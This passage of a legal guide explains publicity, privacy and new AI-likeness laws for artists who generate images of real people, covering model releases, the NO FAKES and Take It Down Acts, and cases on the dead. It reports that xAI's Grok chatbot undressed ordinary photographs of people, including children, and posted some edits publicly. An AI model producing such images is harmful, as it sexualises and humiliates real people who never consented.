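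Hoepker's claim failed even though Congress had restored his copyright from 1996. He couldn't sue over copying done while the photograph was in the public domain. Because Kruger had relied on the old law, Hoepker also had to give formal notice before he could sue over later uses, and he hadn't. The restored copyright lasts through 2055.

Dabney's claim did not depend on any of this. She relied on sections 50 and 51, and Judge Alvin Hellerstein considered each use of her picture separately:

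- **The work on display.** It was art, so free speech protected it. The judge thought it would pass California's transformative test too.
- **The catalogue.** A book that discusses an artist's work is protected speech.
- **The brochures and billboards.** New York lets people advertise a protected work by showing what is in it, so the Whitney could promote the exhibition with Dabney's picture.
- **The shop goods.** The judge found these harder. He held that Dabney's face was on the magnets because it was in Kruger's work, and the museums were selling the art, not her face.

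The reasoning about the magnets is the most useful part for an artist who sells merchandise, but it has limits. The judge contrasted the museum goods with posters of professional wrestlers, which in his view sold nothing but the wrestlers' images. He also warned that his ruling did not turn the right to speak into a right to manufacture in bulk. Kruger's slogan gave the picture a subject other than Dabney, which a plain restyling of the photograph would not do. *Hoepker* is a trial court's ruling, so it doesn't bind other judges.

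### Consent from an open licence or a model release

In 2007 Virgin Mobile's Australian company used a snapshot of Alison Chang, a 16-year-old from Texas, in an advertisement with the slogan "Dump your pen friend", according to Out-Law News' *Lawsuit over Virgin Mobile's use of Flickr girl blames Creative Commons*. Her youth counsellor, Justin Wong, had taken the photo and posted it on the photo-sharing site Flickr under a Creative Commons licence that allowed commercial use with credit. Chang learned of the advertisement from a friend.

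Chang's family and Wong sued in Texas. They also sued Creative Commons for failing to warn photographers clearly enough that its licences don't cover publicity rights, but they soon dropped that claim. In January 2009 the court dismissed the case because it had no jurisdiction over an Australian company that had used the picture only in Australia. Internet Cases' *No personal jurisdiction over Australian defendant in Flickr right of publicity case* explains that the company's use of Flickr's servers did not link it closely enough to Texas, because Chang couldn't show that the photograph had been on a server there.

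The court therefore never decided whether Virgin Mobile needed Chang's consent. But nothing in the licence suggested that she had consented, and Wong couldn't consent for her. An AI-generated version of the snapshot would have raised the same problem if people could still recognise her.

A model release comes from the person shown, but it may not cover everything a generator can do. The model Francheska Pujols signed one for the American clothing chain Rainbow in September 2024. She alleges that Rainbow later used AI to show her in poses, clothes and settings that were never part of the photo shoots, and that one picture exposed underwear she had not modelled. PetaPixel's *Model Sues Fashion Brand After it AI-Generated Pictures of Her* (2026) reports that Rainbow told the New York Post it had used its images properly. Pujols sued in May 2026, withdrew the case within days while the two sides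 tried to settle, and sued again in June.

Her claims include violations of sections 50 and 51, defamation, and false endorsement under the Lanham Act, the federal trade mark statute. She says customers would think she still endorsed Rainbow. Loeb & Loeb's *When Does an AI Alteration Become a New Depiction* (2026) points out that older releases often allow a company to edit or alter photographs but rarely address entirely new pictures of the same person.

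On 8 July Rainbow asked the court to dismiss the case. The Fashion Law's *Rainbow Says Existing Model Releases Already Cover AI-Generated Ads* (2026) quotes the release, which lets the company use her images "without restriction as to changes or transformations". It also allows composites and distortions, and doesn't forbid any particular technology. That broad wording gives Rainbow a serious argument. Pujols can reply that permission to change a photograph covers only existing photographs, and that an image of her in a new pose and a new outfit is a different picture. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

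An artist who relies on an old release should check what it permits, and ask the person for permission again if the output shows them doing something they never did in front of the camera. A new release can explicitly cover AI alteration and set limits, for instance on nudity, products and political messages.

### When copyright law displaces the claim

Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. It can therefore defeat a publicity claim by a person pictured in a photograph if their complaint is about the copying of that photograph.

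In *Maloney v. T3Media* (2017), two former college basketball players sued a company whose website sold downloads of photographs of them from a college sports archive. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the players because the company was distributing the photographs themselves, for buyers' personal use. The court added that people can still sue over their likeness appearing on merchandise or in advertising. In 2001 the same court had allowed a claim by surfers whose photograph Abercrombie & Fitch had bought from the photographer and printed in its clothing catalogue.

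The Second Circuit reached a similar result in *In re Jackson* (2020). Curtis Jackson, the rapper known as 50 Cent, sued another rapper, Rick Ross, for sampling Jackson's song "In Da Club" on a free mixtape. Jackson's record company controlled the copyright in the recording, so he relied on his right of publicity. The court held that copyright law displaced the claim because Jackson was in effect trying to control the use of the recording. It might have decided differently if Ross had falsely implied that Jackson endorsed him or had invaded Jackson's privacy.

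These rulings help most when someone sells an unchanged photograph to hang on a wall. They help less when an output shows the sitter in a new pose, because the sitter is then objecting to the use of their face rather than the distribution of an existing picture.

The reasoning in *Maloney* may not hold once the copyright has lapsed, because the court was concerned about interference with the copyright owner's rights, and a public domain photograph has no such owner. But section 301 covers kinds of work, whether or not their copyright is still in force. The House committee wrote in 1976 that states can't give equivalent protection to a work that has fallen into the public domain. If they could, a sitter could restrict ordinary copies of a photograph that Congress had left free for everyone. This seems the better argument for plain copies, but it offers little help to someone who puts the face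 in an advertisement.

### People in training images

People who appear only in training photographs have a weaker publicity claim than people who appear in outputs, because developers don't normally put those photographs on products or in advertisements. They usually object on privacy grounds. In 2024 Human Rights Watch found links to 170 photographs of Brazilian children in the LAION-5B dataset, many from family blogs and videos with few viewers.

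Illinois has one of the strictest American privacy laws on facial data. It generally requires a company to get a person's consent before collecting a scan of their face's geometry. In 2019 IBM released a dataset for face-recognition research, built from about a million openly licensed Flickr photographs. Two Illinois residents who appeared in it sued Microsoft and Amazon, which had downloaded the dataset. A federal court in Washington state ruled for both companies in 2022 because the relevant conduct had not taken place mainly in Illinois. Training an image generator may not involve measuring faces, so the law may not apply to it.

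An artist who fine-tunes a model on twenty pictures of a neighbour has made their own training set. If the neighbour is recognisable in the outputs, the artist is in a much worse legal position than someone who uses a general-purpose generator.

### Examples B and C as an art print and an advertisement

Suppose the stained-glass window in example B is still recognisable as the musician. In California, the artist is safest making a single window, because the *Comedy III* court wrote that the state has little if any interest in preventing the sale of original, one-off works of art. An edition of 500 is much closer to Saderup's lithographs, because people would mainly be buying the musician's face in a conventional portrait that had only changed medium. The artist would have a better case if the musician were one small figure in a window about the music industry, or so distorted that the picture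 no longer served as a portrait.

In New York, a small edition is probably lawful even without such a transformation. Mugs showing only the musician's face are riskier because a court could compare them to the wrestling posters.

If a guitar shop uses the window in an advertisement without the musician's consent, it will probably lose a lawsuit by the musician in either state, and the musician could also claim false endorsement. But the artist could probably show the window on a poster for their own New York exhibition, as the Whitney did with Kruger's work.

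The private person in example C is in some ways less able than the musician to object to an art print. In California, a judge may ask whether the picture's value comes from the sitter's fame, and a private person has none, which favours the artist. New York protects art whether or not the sitter is famous. The artist's greater risk is a realistic output that shows the person doing something shameful, because a private person has to prove only negligence in a defamation case.

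If a café instead generates an advertisement showing this person drinking its coffee, the facts are close to Chang's, and the CC0 release is no defence. In California the person could claim at least $750 without proving that their face had any commercial value. The café doesn't need this particular face, so it could avoid the problem by leaving the snapshot out and asking the generator for an invented customer.

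## What do the new laws on AI likenesses add?

The new laws mostly target realistic pictures and leave recognisable paintings and cartoons to the older publicity claims. The broadest American proposal, the NO FAKES Act, would let anyone object to a realistic output of themselves, even if nobody sells it or uses it in an advertisement. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026. The main federal law in force, the Take It Down Act, covers only intimate images. The European Union's labelling rule may require an artist to label a realistic output, but it does not require the consent of the person shown.

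### The NO FAKES Act in Congress

The current bill is the fourth version in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. Its sponsors introduced it on 20 May 2026 as S. 4591 in the Senate and H.R. 8915 in the House. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it by voice vote on 18 June. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that three Republicans and one Democrat on the committee raised concerns, mostly about free speech.

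One of them, Ted Cruz, later stopped the bill on the Senate floor. On 30 September its Republican co-sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), Cruz asked whether the bill could cover satire from The Onion or the AI-generated pictures that President Trump posts. Chris Coons, the bill's Democratic sponsor, answered that it had already been through hearings and committee revisions. On 21 November, Bryan Lourd, who runs the talent agency CAA, was still urging Congress to pass the bill (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*).

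### What the bill would cover

The committee's text, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated and "highly realistic" electronic representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual. Still images count, as do video and sound. One of these must also be true:

- The person did not actually appear in the picture.
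- The person did appear, but someone has materially altered the "fundamental character" of the appearance.

Brightening a portrait would not meet this definition, but moving the sitter to a political rally they never attended probably would. The stained-glass window in example B is probably not a digital replica because it is not highly realistic, even if fans easily recognise the musician. The bill doesn't define "highly realistic", so it is unclear whether a painted scene with a photographic face would count.

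An artist would be liable for making a replica available to the public without permission, but not for generating one and keeping it private. The artist would be liable only if they knew the picture was an unauthorised replica or deliberately avoided finding out. Someone who uploads a stranger's snapshot and asks for a realistic new scene would find it hard to deny knowing. Because the bill uses the word "electronic", an artist might argue that it doesn't cover a paper print, but it would still cover the preview picture in an online shop.

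Unlike California's and New York's older statutes, the bill does not require the use to involve a product, advertising or trade. This is the main thing it adds for private people, whose faces rarely appear in advertisements.

The bill would also make developers liable for a product designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of "specifically identified" people, or marketed for that purpose. Someone who fine-tunes a model to reproduce one actress's face and posts it for others to download is a likely target. A general-purpose generator is not, because the bill protects developers whose products are merely capable of making replicas. Inserra (of the libertarian Cato Institute) therefore overstates the bill's reach when he writes in *NO FAKES, Real Censorship* (2026) that building a tool capable of making a replica would become illegal. His example of an app that animates old photographs is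 closer to what the bill covers, but such an app has an obvious use with people who consent and isn't aimed at particular people.

The bill also gives some protection to an artist who asks an AI for an invented person. It excuses a purely coincidental resemblance to someone who has no public recognition, or whose likeness has no commercial value. A disclaimer doesn't help prove the coincidence, and telling viewers that a replica is unauthorised or AI-generated is not a defence.

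### Permission from the person shown

The right belongs to the person shown, so a photographer's permission or CC0 release would not authorise a replica. While that person is alive, a licence would have to meet several conditions:

- The person signs it in writing.
- It describes the intended uses of the replica reasonably specifically.
- It lasts no more than ten years.
- For someone under 18, it lasts no more than five years, ends at 18 and needs a court's approval.

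A union agreement that deals with digital replicas can replace these rules. Without such an agreement, a release that allows any "changes or transformations", like the one the model Francheska Pujols signed for Rainbow, might be too vague. But the bill would not help Pujols, because it applies only to contracts signed after it becomes law.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that campaigns for free speech and privacy online, fears that people will sign away the new right. In June 2026 it joined the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups in a letter to the committee. The letter's examples are a background actor who signs a release on set and a user who clicks through a website's terms.

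The bill addresses part of this objection, since nobody could fully transfer the right during their lifetime, and its limits on licences are stricter than those in many current contracts. But it doesn't remove the pressure to sign, and an actor who needs the job may accept ten years of specified uses as readily as an unlimited release. A company could also keep using a finished replica after the licence ended, if the licence had allowed that use.

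### The exceptions, and the lack of one for art

The bill exempts these uses:

- News, public affairs and sports coverage, if the replica is relevant to the subject.
- Documentary, historical or biographical portrayals of the person, including some fiction, unless they give the false impression of being authentic.
- Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, if they are "bona fide" and consistent with the public interest.
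- Fleeting or negligible uses.
- Relevant advertisements for works that fall under these exceptions.

None of them applies if the replica shows sexually explicit conduct.

The list contains no general exception for art. A realistic fictional portrait that comments on nothing might be lawful under New York's cases on art, yet fit none of the listed categories. The artist could still rely on the First Amendment, which overrides any statute, but would have to make that argument in court. Inserra objects that a closed list will outlaw speech that courts have already protected. This objection is stronger than the one he makes about tools.

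He also objects to the words "bona fide" and "public interest", because the person depicted can always argue that a hostile picture serves no public interest. By his account, Senator Peter Welch, a co-sponsor, told the committee that the bill was needed to stop an AI-generated advertisement attacking a Vermont congresswoman, because the advertisement "was not satire". Political attacks are among the speech that American courts protect most strongly, so a co-sponsor's expectation that the bill will reach one is a bad sign for the exceptions.

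### Takedowns and damages

Most disputes would probably begin with a takedown notice, not a lawsuit. The procedure resembles the one for copyright complaints under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act:

1. The person, or someone acting for them, sends the website a signed notice. It identifies the picture and states a good-faith belief that the picture is an unauthorised replica and that no exception applies.
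2. The website removes the picture as soon as is technologically and practically feasible. A site built around users' uploads must also remove identical copies that people post later.
3. The artist can send a counter-notice, which needs a signature in front of a notary and an explanation, under penalty of perjury, of why the removal was a mistake.
4. The website may then restore the picture after at least 14 days, but doesn't have to. If the complainant sues, the picture comes down again.

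The artist has a heavier burden than the complainant. A complainant can sign a notice electronically in minutes, while an artist has to visit a notary and accept the risk of being sued in federal court. The complainant can also subpoena the website for the artist's identity, and a court clerk issues the subpoena without a judge considering whether the complaint has merit.

A website that ignores valid notices risks more than one that removes lawful pictures. The fixed damages depend on who is responsible:

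| Who made the replica available | Fixed damages |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that made a good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that made no such effort | $5,000 per copy or display, up to $750,000 per work |

A claimant can instead recover actual losses plus the infringer's profits, if the total is higher. A winning claimant always gets reasonable legal fees, but a winning defendant gets them only if the claimant sued in bad faith.

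EFF warns that these sums will lead websites to remove pictures before checking whether they are lawful. It correctly points out that the bill doesn't protect a website that misjudges whether something is satire or news. The bill limits damages for a website that reasonably believed a picture was not a digital replica, but not for one that reasonably believed a replica was parody. EFF's figure of $750,000 for a wrong guess is less representative, since a website that tries to follow the rules would owe $25,000.

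The bill requires websites to match a "digital fingerprint" unique to one piece of material, and it rules out any wider duty to monitor uploads. Another EFF post, *Tell Congress* (2026), argues that websites would need filters that look for anything resembling a replica, not just exact matches. The bill doesn't require such filters, but a cautious website might still choose one, and an artist whose lawful portrait it blocked would have little recourse.

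The Council for Innovation Promotion, which campaigns for stronger intellectual property rights, says the fear of over-removal is speculation. Its *Fact Check* (2026) points to the exceptions for satire and news and to the penalties for false notices. These penalties have since risen from $5,000 to $25,000 per notice and now apply to anyone who fails to consider the exceptions in good faith. But the same penalty applies to counter-notices, so an artist who isn't sure whether a picture counts as satire may decide not to defend it.

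Experience with copyright notices also supports the critics. Inserra cites studies in which the share of false or improper notices ranged from 5% to 70%. That range is too wide to predict how often people would misuse the new system, but it shows that a penalty written into law doesn't prevent misuse.

### Why supporters want a federal law

Supporters argue that a person's protection shouldn't depend on where they live. The Council for Innovation Promotion describes current law as a patchwork of uneven and often outdated state rules. Roll Call reports that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA collected more than 16,000 signatures for the bill, and that YouTube and TikTok support it.

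The bill would set a national minimum but leave some state laws in place. It would override state claims about digital replicas in expressive works, except for claims that existed on 2 January 2025 and state laws on sexual and election-related replicas. An artist in California or Tennessee would therefore have to comply with both the federal law and the state's older one. The technology trade group NetChoice complains that the bill fails to deliver the uniform standard its sponsors promised.

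### Intimate images under the Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025 and has two parts. The first makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without their consent. The ban includes "digital forgeries", which are AI-generated or altered images that a reasonable person could not distinguish from authentic ones. According to the Free Speech Coalition's *Reminder*, this part applies to whoever publishes the image, not the website that hosts it.

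For a forgery of an adult, the U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) adds three conditions. The image must not show something the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. It must not be a matter of public concern. The publisher must have intended to cause harm, including psychological or reputational harm, or the publication must have caused it. An offender faces up to two years in prison. Separate, stricter rules apply to forgeries of children.

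The act has no explicit exception for art or satire. An artist could argue that a nude satire of a politician is a matter of public concern, but a safer defence would be that nobody could mistake it for a photograph. A visibly painted nude is not a digital forgery, though it might still lead to a claim under another law.

The second part took effect on 19 May 2026. Websites and apps that mainly host users' content must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this rule and sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells people to report websites that miss the deadline. Unlike the NO FAKES Act, this law has no counter-notice procedure for the person who posted the image.

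### Grok and edits of ordinary photographs

Around the turn of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, discovered that it would edit ordinary photographs of people, including children, to put them in bikinis or otherwise undress them. Techdirt, a technology policy blog, reports that Musk joined in, asking for a picture of himself in a bikini, and later warned that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would suffer consequences. Police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children.

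The lawsuits concern whether xAI is responsible as well as its users. In January 2026 the writer Ashley St. Clair sued the company in New York, alleging that Grok kept producing sexualised pictures of her after she had objected. Other people have brought similar claims. In July xAI sued a user over such images, which fits its position that the person who gives the instruction is to blame.

The Take It Down Act only partly addresses these edits. It covers nudity and sexual acts, and a picture of an adult in a bikini usually shows neither. Its criminal provisions also apply to publishing, so they don't clearly reach a developer whose program made the picture. But when Grok posted its edits publicly on X, xAI's own product both made and published them, which makes xAI's position harder to defend than that of a developer whose users download pictures privately.

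Minnesota has gone further and banned "nudification" technology itself. xAI sued in July 2026 to block the ban, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. Techdirt condemns Grok's edits but argues that the law is far too broad and that xAI is probably right about it. A ban on a tool can block lawful uses, such as an artist's nude study of a consenting model, that a ban on publishing harmful pictures would allow.

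### Tennessee and New York

Tennessee's ELVIS Act took effect on 1 July 2024. Roll Call describes it as a model for the NO FAKES Act, particularly in letting record companies enforce their artists' rights. The Tennessee law is best known for protecting singers' voices, but it also covers photographs and likenesses, and a picture doesn't have to be highly realistic to be covered. A person can be liable for knowingly making someone's likeness available to the public without permission, or for distributing a tool whose primary purpose is to produce unauthorised likenesses.

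Tennessee's act defines "likeness" in terms of commercial purposes, so a free portrait may fall outside it. It exempts news, criticism, satire, parody and some portrayals of real people, as far as the First Amendment protects them. An artist who sells stylised portraits in Tennessee may therefore face more legal risk from this law than from the NO FAKES Act.

New York has passed several narrower laws. Since January 2025, a contract term there that lets a digital replica replace work a performer would have done in person is generally void if it doesn't describe the uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. The state has also let people sue over realistic fake sexual images of themselves since 2021.

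Another New York law, in force since June 2026, requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers". These are AI-generated figures that look like human performers but are not recognisable as any particular real person. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. Advertisements for films, games and similar works are exempt if the figure appears the same way in the work itself. A café that generates an invented customer to avoid using the person in example C may therefore need to disclose it in New York.

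### Denmark and the European Union

In 2025 the Danish government proposed adding a right in one's own likeness to the country's copyright law. It would let people object when someone publishes a realistic, digitally generated imitation of their face, voice or other personal features without their consent. The right would cover still pictures and protect people who aren't famous. The proposal allows caricature, satire, parody, pastiche and social criticism, unless the picture is misinformation that could seriously harm others. The government first planned for the right to take effect on 31 March 2026. An artist who publishes in Denmark should check whether parliament has adopted it and in what form.

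Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required anyone who makes a "deep fake" with an AI system to disclose that the content is artificial. A deep fake is a picture, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Purely personal, non-professional use is exempt. Developers must also mark outputs so that software can detect them.

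If a work is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, the disclosure can be made in a way that doesn't spoil the display. A line on the wall label or in the caption would probably be enough. The disclosure doesn't give the person shown a right to stop the picture from being used, and it doesn't replace consent where another law requires it. In the United States, the NO FAKES Act would give the person that right even if the picture were labelled.

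### What the image services allow

Image services have rules of their own, and these can be stricter than the law. The published policies have tended to focus on deception and sexual content, not on every upload of a real person:

| Provider | Rule on real people |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (policy of October 2025) | No use of a person's photorealistic image without consent in ways that could confuse viewers about what is authentic |
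| Google (policy of December 2024) | No deceptive impersonation without explicit disclosure, and no intimate images without consent |
| xAI (restriction of January 2026) | No edits by Grok's account on X that put real people in revealing clothing |

Under OpenAI's wording, a cartoon of a friend is easier to justify than a fake news photograph of them. Providers revise these policies often, so an artist should read the current version before uploading a stranger's face. A provider can close an account for a breach even if the output is lawful. Even if a generator accepts a photograph, the person in it may not have consented. An artist who runs an open model at home avoids the provider's filters, but the laws on publishing the result still apply.

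### Example C as a painting and as a photograph

Suppose an artist uploads the snapshot of the private person in example C and generates two images from it. One looks like an oil painting of the person in the original setting, and the other looks like a news photograph of them speaking at a political rally they never attended. The artist offers both for sale online without asking the person.

| Law | Oil painting | Realistic rally picture |
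|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act, if Congress passes it | Probably not covered | Covered, unless an exception applies |
| Take It Down Act | Not covered | Not covered, because it isn't intimate |
| ELVIS Act | Possibly covered | Probably covered, subject to free speech |
| New York's disclosure law | Not covered | Not covered, because the person is recognisable |
| Danish proposal | Probably not covered | Covered, unless it is satire or similar |
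| EU labelling duty | Probably no label needed | Label needed |

Under current law, the person in the rally picture might have no good claim if the artist gave the picture away and the rally was for a respectable cause. If the NO FAKES Act passed, they could send a takedown notice and seek $5,000 without proving any harm.

The artist might defend the rally picture as commentary on how easily people believe photographs. That argument would be more convincing if the picture appeared in a project about fabricated news than if the artist sold it as a portrait.

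## Who may object on behalf of people who have died?

When the person in a photograph has died, usually only their heirs can bring a claim, and only where state law lets the right of publicity outlast death. That right mainly covers products and advertising. Claims for defamation and invasion of privacy generally end when the person dies, so the law may allow an artist to publish a humiliating picture of somebody's great-grandmother. Descendants still object to such pictures, and a university and an AI company have both yielded to objections that might have failed in court.

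### How long the right lasts

| State | Duration after death | Whose likeness |
|---|---|---|
| California | 70 years | People whose likeness had commercial value when they died, or because they died |
| New York | 40 years | The same, but only people who lived in New York when they died and who died on or after 29 May 2021 |
| Tennessee | 10 years, then for as long as the heirs keep using the likeness commercially | Anyone |
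| Massachusetts | None, according to a trial judge's 2021 ruling | Nobody |

California's rule is section 3344.1 of its Civil Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces. The words about value "because of" death date from 2010. Fennimore, in *Reconciling California's Pre, Post, and Per Mortem Rights of Publicity*, traces them to a controversy over anti-war T-shirts with the names of American soldiers killed in Iraq.

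New York's cut-off date is easy to miss because, as Ochoa points out in *New York’s New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*, it is in a part of the 2020 act that was never added to the state's code. In Tennessee, after the first ten years, the right of publicity ends if the heirs don't use it for two years.

Under these limits, heirs have no claim over most very old photographs. As of December 2026, California's right does not cover anyone who died before December 1956. Most people in family albums had likenesses with no commercial value when they died, so their heirs have no claim in California or New York, even if the death was recent.

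### Which heirs, and which state's law

A person can sell the right while alive or leave it to someone in a will. Otherwise, in California it passes to the surviving spouse, children and grandchildren, or to the parents if there are none of these. If no such relative survives, the right ends. A more distant descendant would have to show that each earlier owner passed it on. New York follows its ordinary inheritance rules, according to Counsel Stack's *§ 50-f. Right of publicity*. In both states, the heirs who act must together hold more than half of the right, so one grandchild may be unable to act alone.

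Both states also keep public registers of people who claim these rights. Under California law, heirs can't recover damages for uses that occurred before they registered, and under New York law they can't sue over those uses at all. An artist can search both registers online before printing anything.

Courts usually decide whether a person's right of publicity survives death by applying the law of the place where the person lived when they died. Marilyn Monroe died in Los Angeles, but her estate had told the tax authorities that she lived in New York, which then didn't recognize the right after a person's death. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit held the estate's successors to that statement, so they couldn't stop photographers' archives from selling pictures of her. A few states don't follow this approach. Indiana applies its right, which lasts 100 years after death, to any use within the state,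 wherever the person lived. An artist who advertises nationally therefore can't rely on one state's law.

### Prints and digital replicas

California exempts a "single and original work of art" but doesn't clearly exempt an edition of prints, so an artist who sells prints probably has to pass the transformative test from the Three Stooges case. New York exempts any "work of art or other visual work", whether or not it is unique. In both states the exemption also covers advertisements for the artwork itself, but not a use that amounts to advertising another product.

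Both states have since added rules on digital replicas of the dead, and New York amended its version in December 2025, according to BillTrack50's *NY S08391* (2025). Neither rule covers still images, although both definitions of a digital replica mention images. California's rule imposes liability only when a replica is used in an audiovisual work or a sound recording, and the statute defines an audiovisual work as a series of related images. New York's rule covers the same kinds of work and live music, and protects only people who performed for a living. The older rules on merchandise and advertising continue to apply to still images.

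California's rule may apply to an artist who animates a still photograph of someone who has died. It sets minimum damages of $10,000 and has exceptions much like those in the NO FAKES Act. The 2025 version of that bill would have let heirs control digital replicas nationwide for up to 70 years after a person's death.

### Could Florence Owens Thompson's heirs object?

Florence Owens Thompson, the mother in "Migrant Mother" (example A), died in Scotts Valley, California, on 16 September 1983, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Migrant Madonna*. She had lived in the state for decades, so California law probably governs. The statute covers people who died before it existed, and any right her heirs hold lasts until September 2053.

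Shades Of The Departed (2008), a blog about old photographs, asked whether Florence Thompson's descendants hold such a right. The answer depends on whether her likeness had commercial value when she died. She was famous enough that the San Francisco Chronicle's *Florence Thompson, 'Migrant Mother,' Dies* (1983) identified her by the photograph's title. When her children appealed for help with her medical bills that year, strangers sent more than $15,000 according to Smithsonian Magazine, or more than $35,000 according to Pruitt.

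Gifts to a sick woman are weak evidence of commercial value, because the donors weren't buying anything. The T-shirts and trinkets with Thompson's picture that Smarthistory, an art history site, mentions are better evidence, but the heirs would have to show that such goods, or a demand for them, existed by 1983. The statute doesn't require Thompson to have sold her own image. An advertiser could argue that the value lay in Lange's photograph and not in Thompson, but that argument is difficult because the statutory test is whether a person's "photograph, or likeness" had commercial value. The heirs probably have the better case, though a court could disagree.

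If they do hold the right, the consequences for an AI-generated oil painting of "Migrant Mother" would be roughly these:

- **One original painting.** California's exemption for single works of art probably protects it.
- **An edition of prints.** This is uncertain. A plain restyling resembles the Three Stooges lithographs, while a version that moves the family to a present-day motel has more to say about poverty and a better claim to be transformative.
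- **An advertisement for a bank.** The heirs could claim at least $750, on much the same terms as a living person, and the court could add punitive damages.

The same advertisement shown only in New York would not violate New York's statute, because Thompson lived in California and died before 2021. Any of her children in the photograph who are still alive have rights of their own if people can recognise them, but the two older children hide their faces in the famous frame.

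Thompson wanted more control than any of these laws gives her heirs. In 1958 she wrote to the magazine U.S. Camera, insisting that it consult her before publishing the picture again and asking it to recall the issue.

### Lanier v. Harvard

In 1850 the Harvard scientist Louis Agassiz had a studio in South Carolina photograph enslaved people to support his theory that Black and white people had separate origins. Renty Taylor had to undress, and his daughter Delia had to pose naked to the waist. A researcher found the daguerreotypes, an early kind of photograph on a metal plate, in a Harvard museum's attic in 1976.

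Tamara Lanier, who traces her family to Renty, wrote to Harvard in 2011 to ask how it used the pictures and to offer evidence of her descent for review. A museum official later told Lanier's local newspaper that she had shown no direct connection. In 2017 Harvard put Renty's picture on a book cover and a conference programme without telling her, and in 2019 she sued.

In June 2022, Massachusetts's highest court rejected Lanier's claim to own the daguerreotypes, partly because she had sued too late (Kafker, 2022, *Tamara Lanier vs. President and Fellows of Harvard College*). The court also held that being in a photograph doesn't make someone its owner, even if they were coerced, so Renty and Delia had no property in the pictures for a descendant to inherit. Justice Kafker noted that Massachusetts punishes people who secretly photograph someone naked, but doesn't give the victim ownership of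 the pictures.

The court did let Lanier sue for emotional distress. Harvard had been complicit in making the pictures, so once she came forward with evidence, it had to take reasonable care in how it answered her. But free speech limited this claim too. Harvard could be liable only for how it treated Lanier herself, not for using the daguerreotypes to discuss the history of slavery, even if it did so badly.

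Lanier also claimed that Harvard used the portraits commercially without consent. The trial judge dismissed that claim because the Massachusetts statute doesn't provide for it to survive the death of the person pictured. Lanier didn't argue the point on appeal, so the higher court never reviewed it.

The parties settled in May 2025. Harvard agreed to give up the pictures of Renty, Delia and five other people, and the settlement included a confidential payment, according to *Harvard returns photos of enslaved ancestors after lawsuit* from Ben Crump Law, the firm of one of Lanier's lawyers. WBUR's *Early photos of enslaved people in 1850 head home from Harvard* (2026) reports that the daguerreotypes are now at the International African American Museum in Charleston, which plans to exhibit photographs made from them. Harvard said it had always wanted to place them in a museum but couldn't confirm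 that Lanier was related to the people shown. Cultural Property News' *Lanier v. Harvard Settles* notes that the settlement set no precedent.

Renty's descendants would probably fail if they sued an artist who uploaded a scan of his portrait today. The copyright expired long ago, and Harvard owed Lanier a duty because it had played a part in making the picture. Lanier's objection to the artist's use would be just as serious, but she would have no obvious way to enforce it.

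Giving one party full control over such pictures also has drawbacks. Harvard once threatened to sue the artist Carrie Mae Weems for using the same daguerreotypes in her installation *From Here I Saw What Happened and I Cried*, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). In it, Weems condemns how photographers had treated Black people. An owner or heir with a veto could have stopped the work.

### The videos of Martin Luther King Jr.

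A company can give an estate more control than the law does. In autumn 2025, OpenAI launched Sora 2, an app that makes realistic videos. Users soon made fake footage of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and fleeing the police (Michigan Public, 2025). His daughter Bernice King called such uses of his image "demeaning, disjointed" (Gutierrez, 2025).

On 16 October OpenAI and the King estate announced that the company had paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. CP24's *OpenAI's Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes after his family complained* (2025) reports that OpenAI saw "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but concluded that families should ultimately control the likeness. OpenAI invited other estates to opt out too.

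The King estate's objection had some basis in law. Georgia, where King lived, has recognised a right of publicity after death since 1982, when its highest court ruled in a dispute over plastic busts of him. But the busts were merchandise, while many of the videos were jokes that were free to watch, which courts protect more strongly than merchandise. OpenAI acted before a court had decided whether the estate's right outweighed that protection.

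An opt-out of this kind works best for famous families with lawyers. There may be no one with clear authority to speak for Renty Taylor, and most people in old photographs have no estate. The policy also lets a family block respectful or critical portrayals as well as insulting ones.

### The Khmer Rouge portraits

In April 2021 Vice published colourised portraits of prisoners from S-21, the Khmer Rouge prison in Phnom Penh where guards tortured and killed thousands of people. The Irish artist Matt Loughrey had made them from the archive of the Tuol Sleng Genocide Museum without permission, according to The Art Newspaper (2021). He had edited some of the faces so that the prisoners seemed to smile. The news site VOD compared the portraits with the museum's photographs and found that none of the women who smiled in his versions smiled in the originals.

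Loughrey said he wanted to humanise the victims, according to The Independent's *Cambodia condemns photo artist who ‘added smiles’ to images*. Cambodia's culture ministry said he had harmed the victims' dignity and the truth of the country's history, and might have broken its archives law. Vice took its article down. Norng Chan Phal, who survived the prison as a child, told reporters that the victims "never had a chance to smile". Lloyd quotes him and argues that some photographs should be left alone.

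Loughrey's critics had two complaints. One was that he had falsified evidence. The portraits document what happened to these prisoners, and a viewer who saw only his versions would have learned something untrue about their last days. He could have addressed much of this complaint by clearly labeling his versions and linking to the originals.

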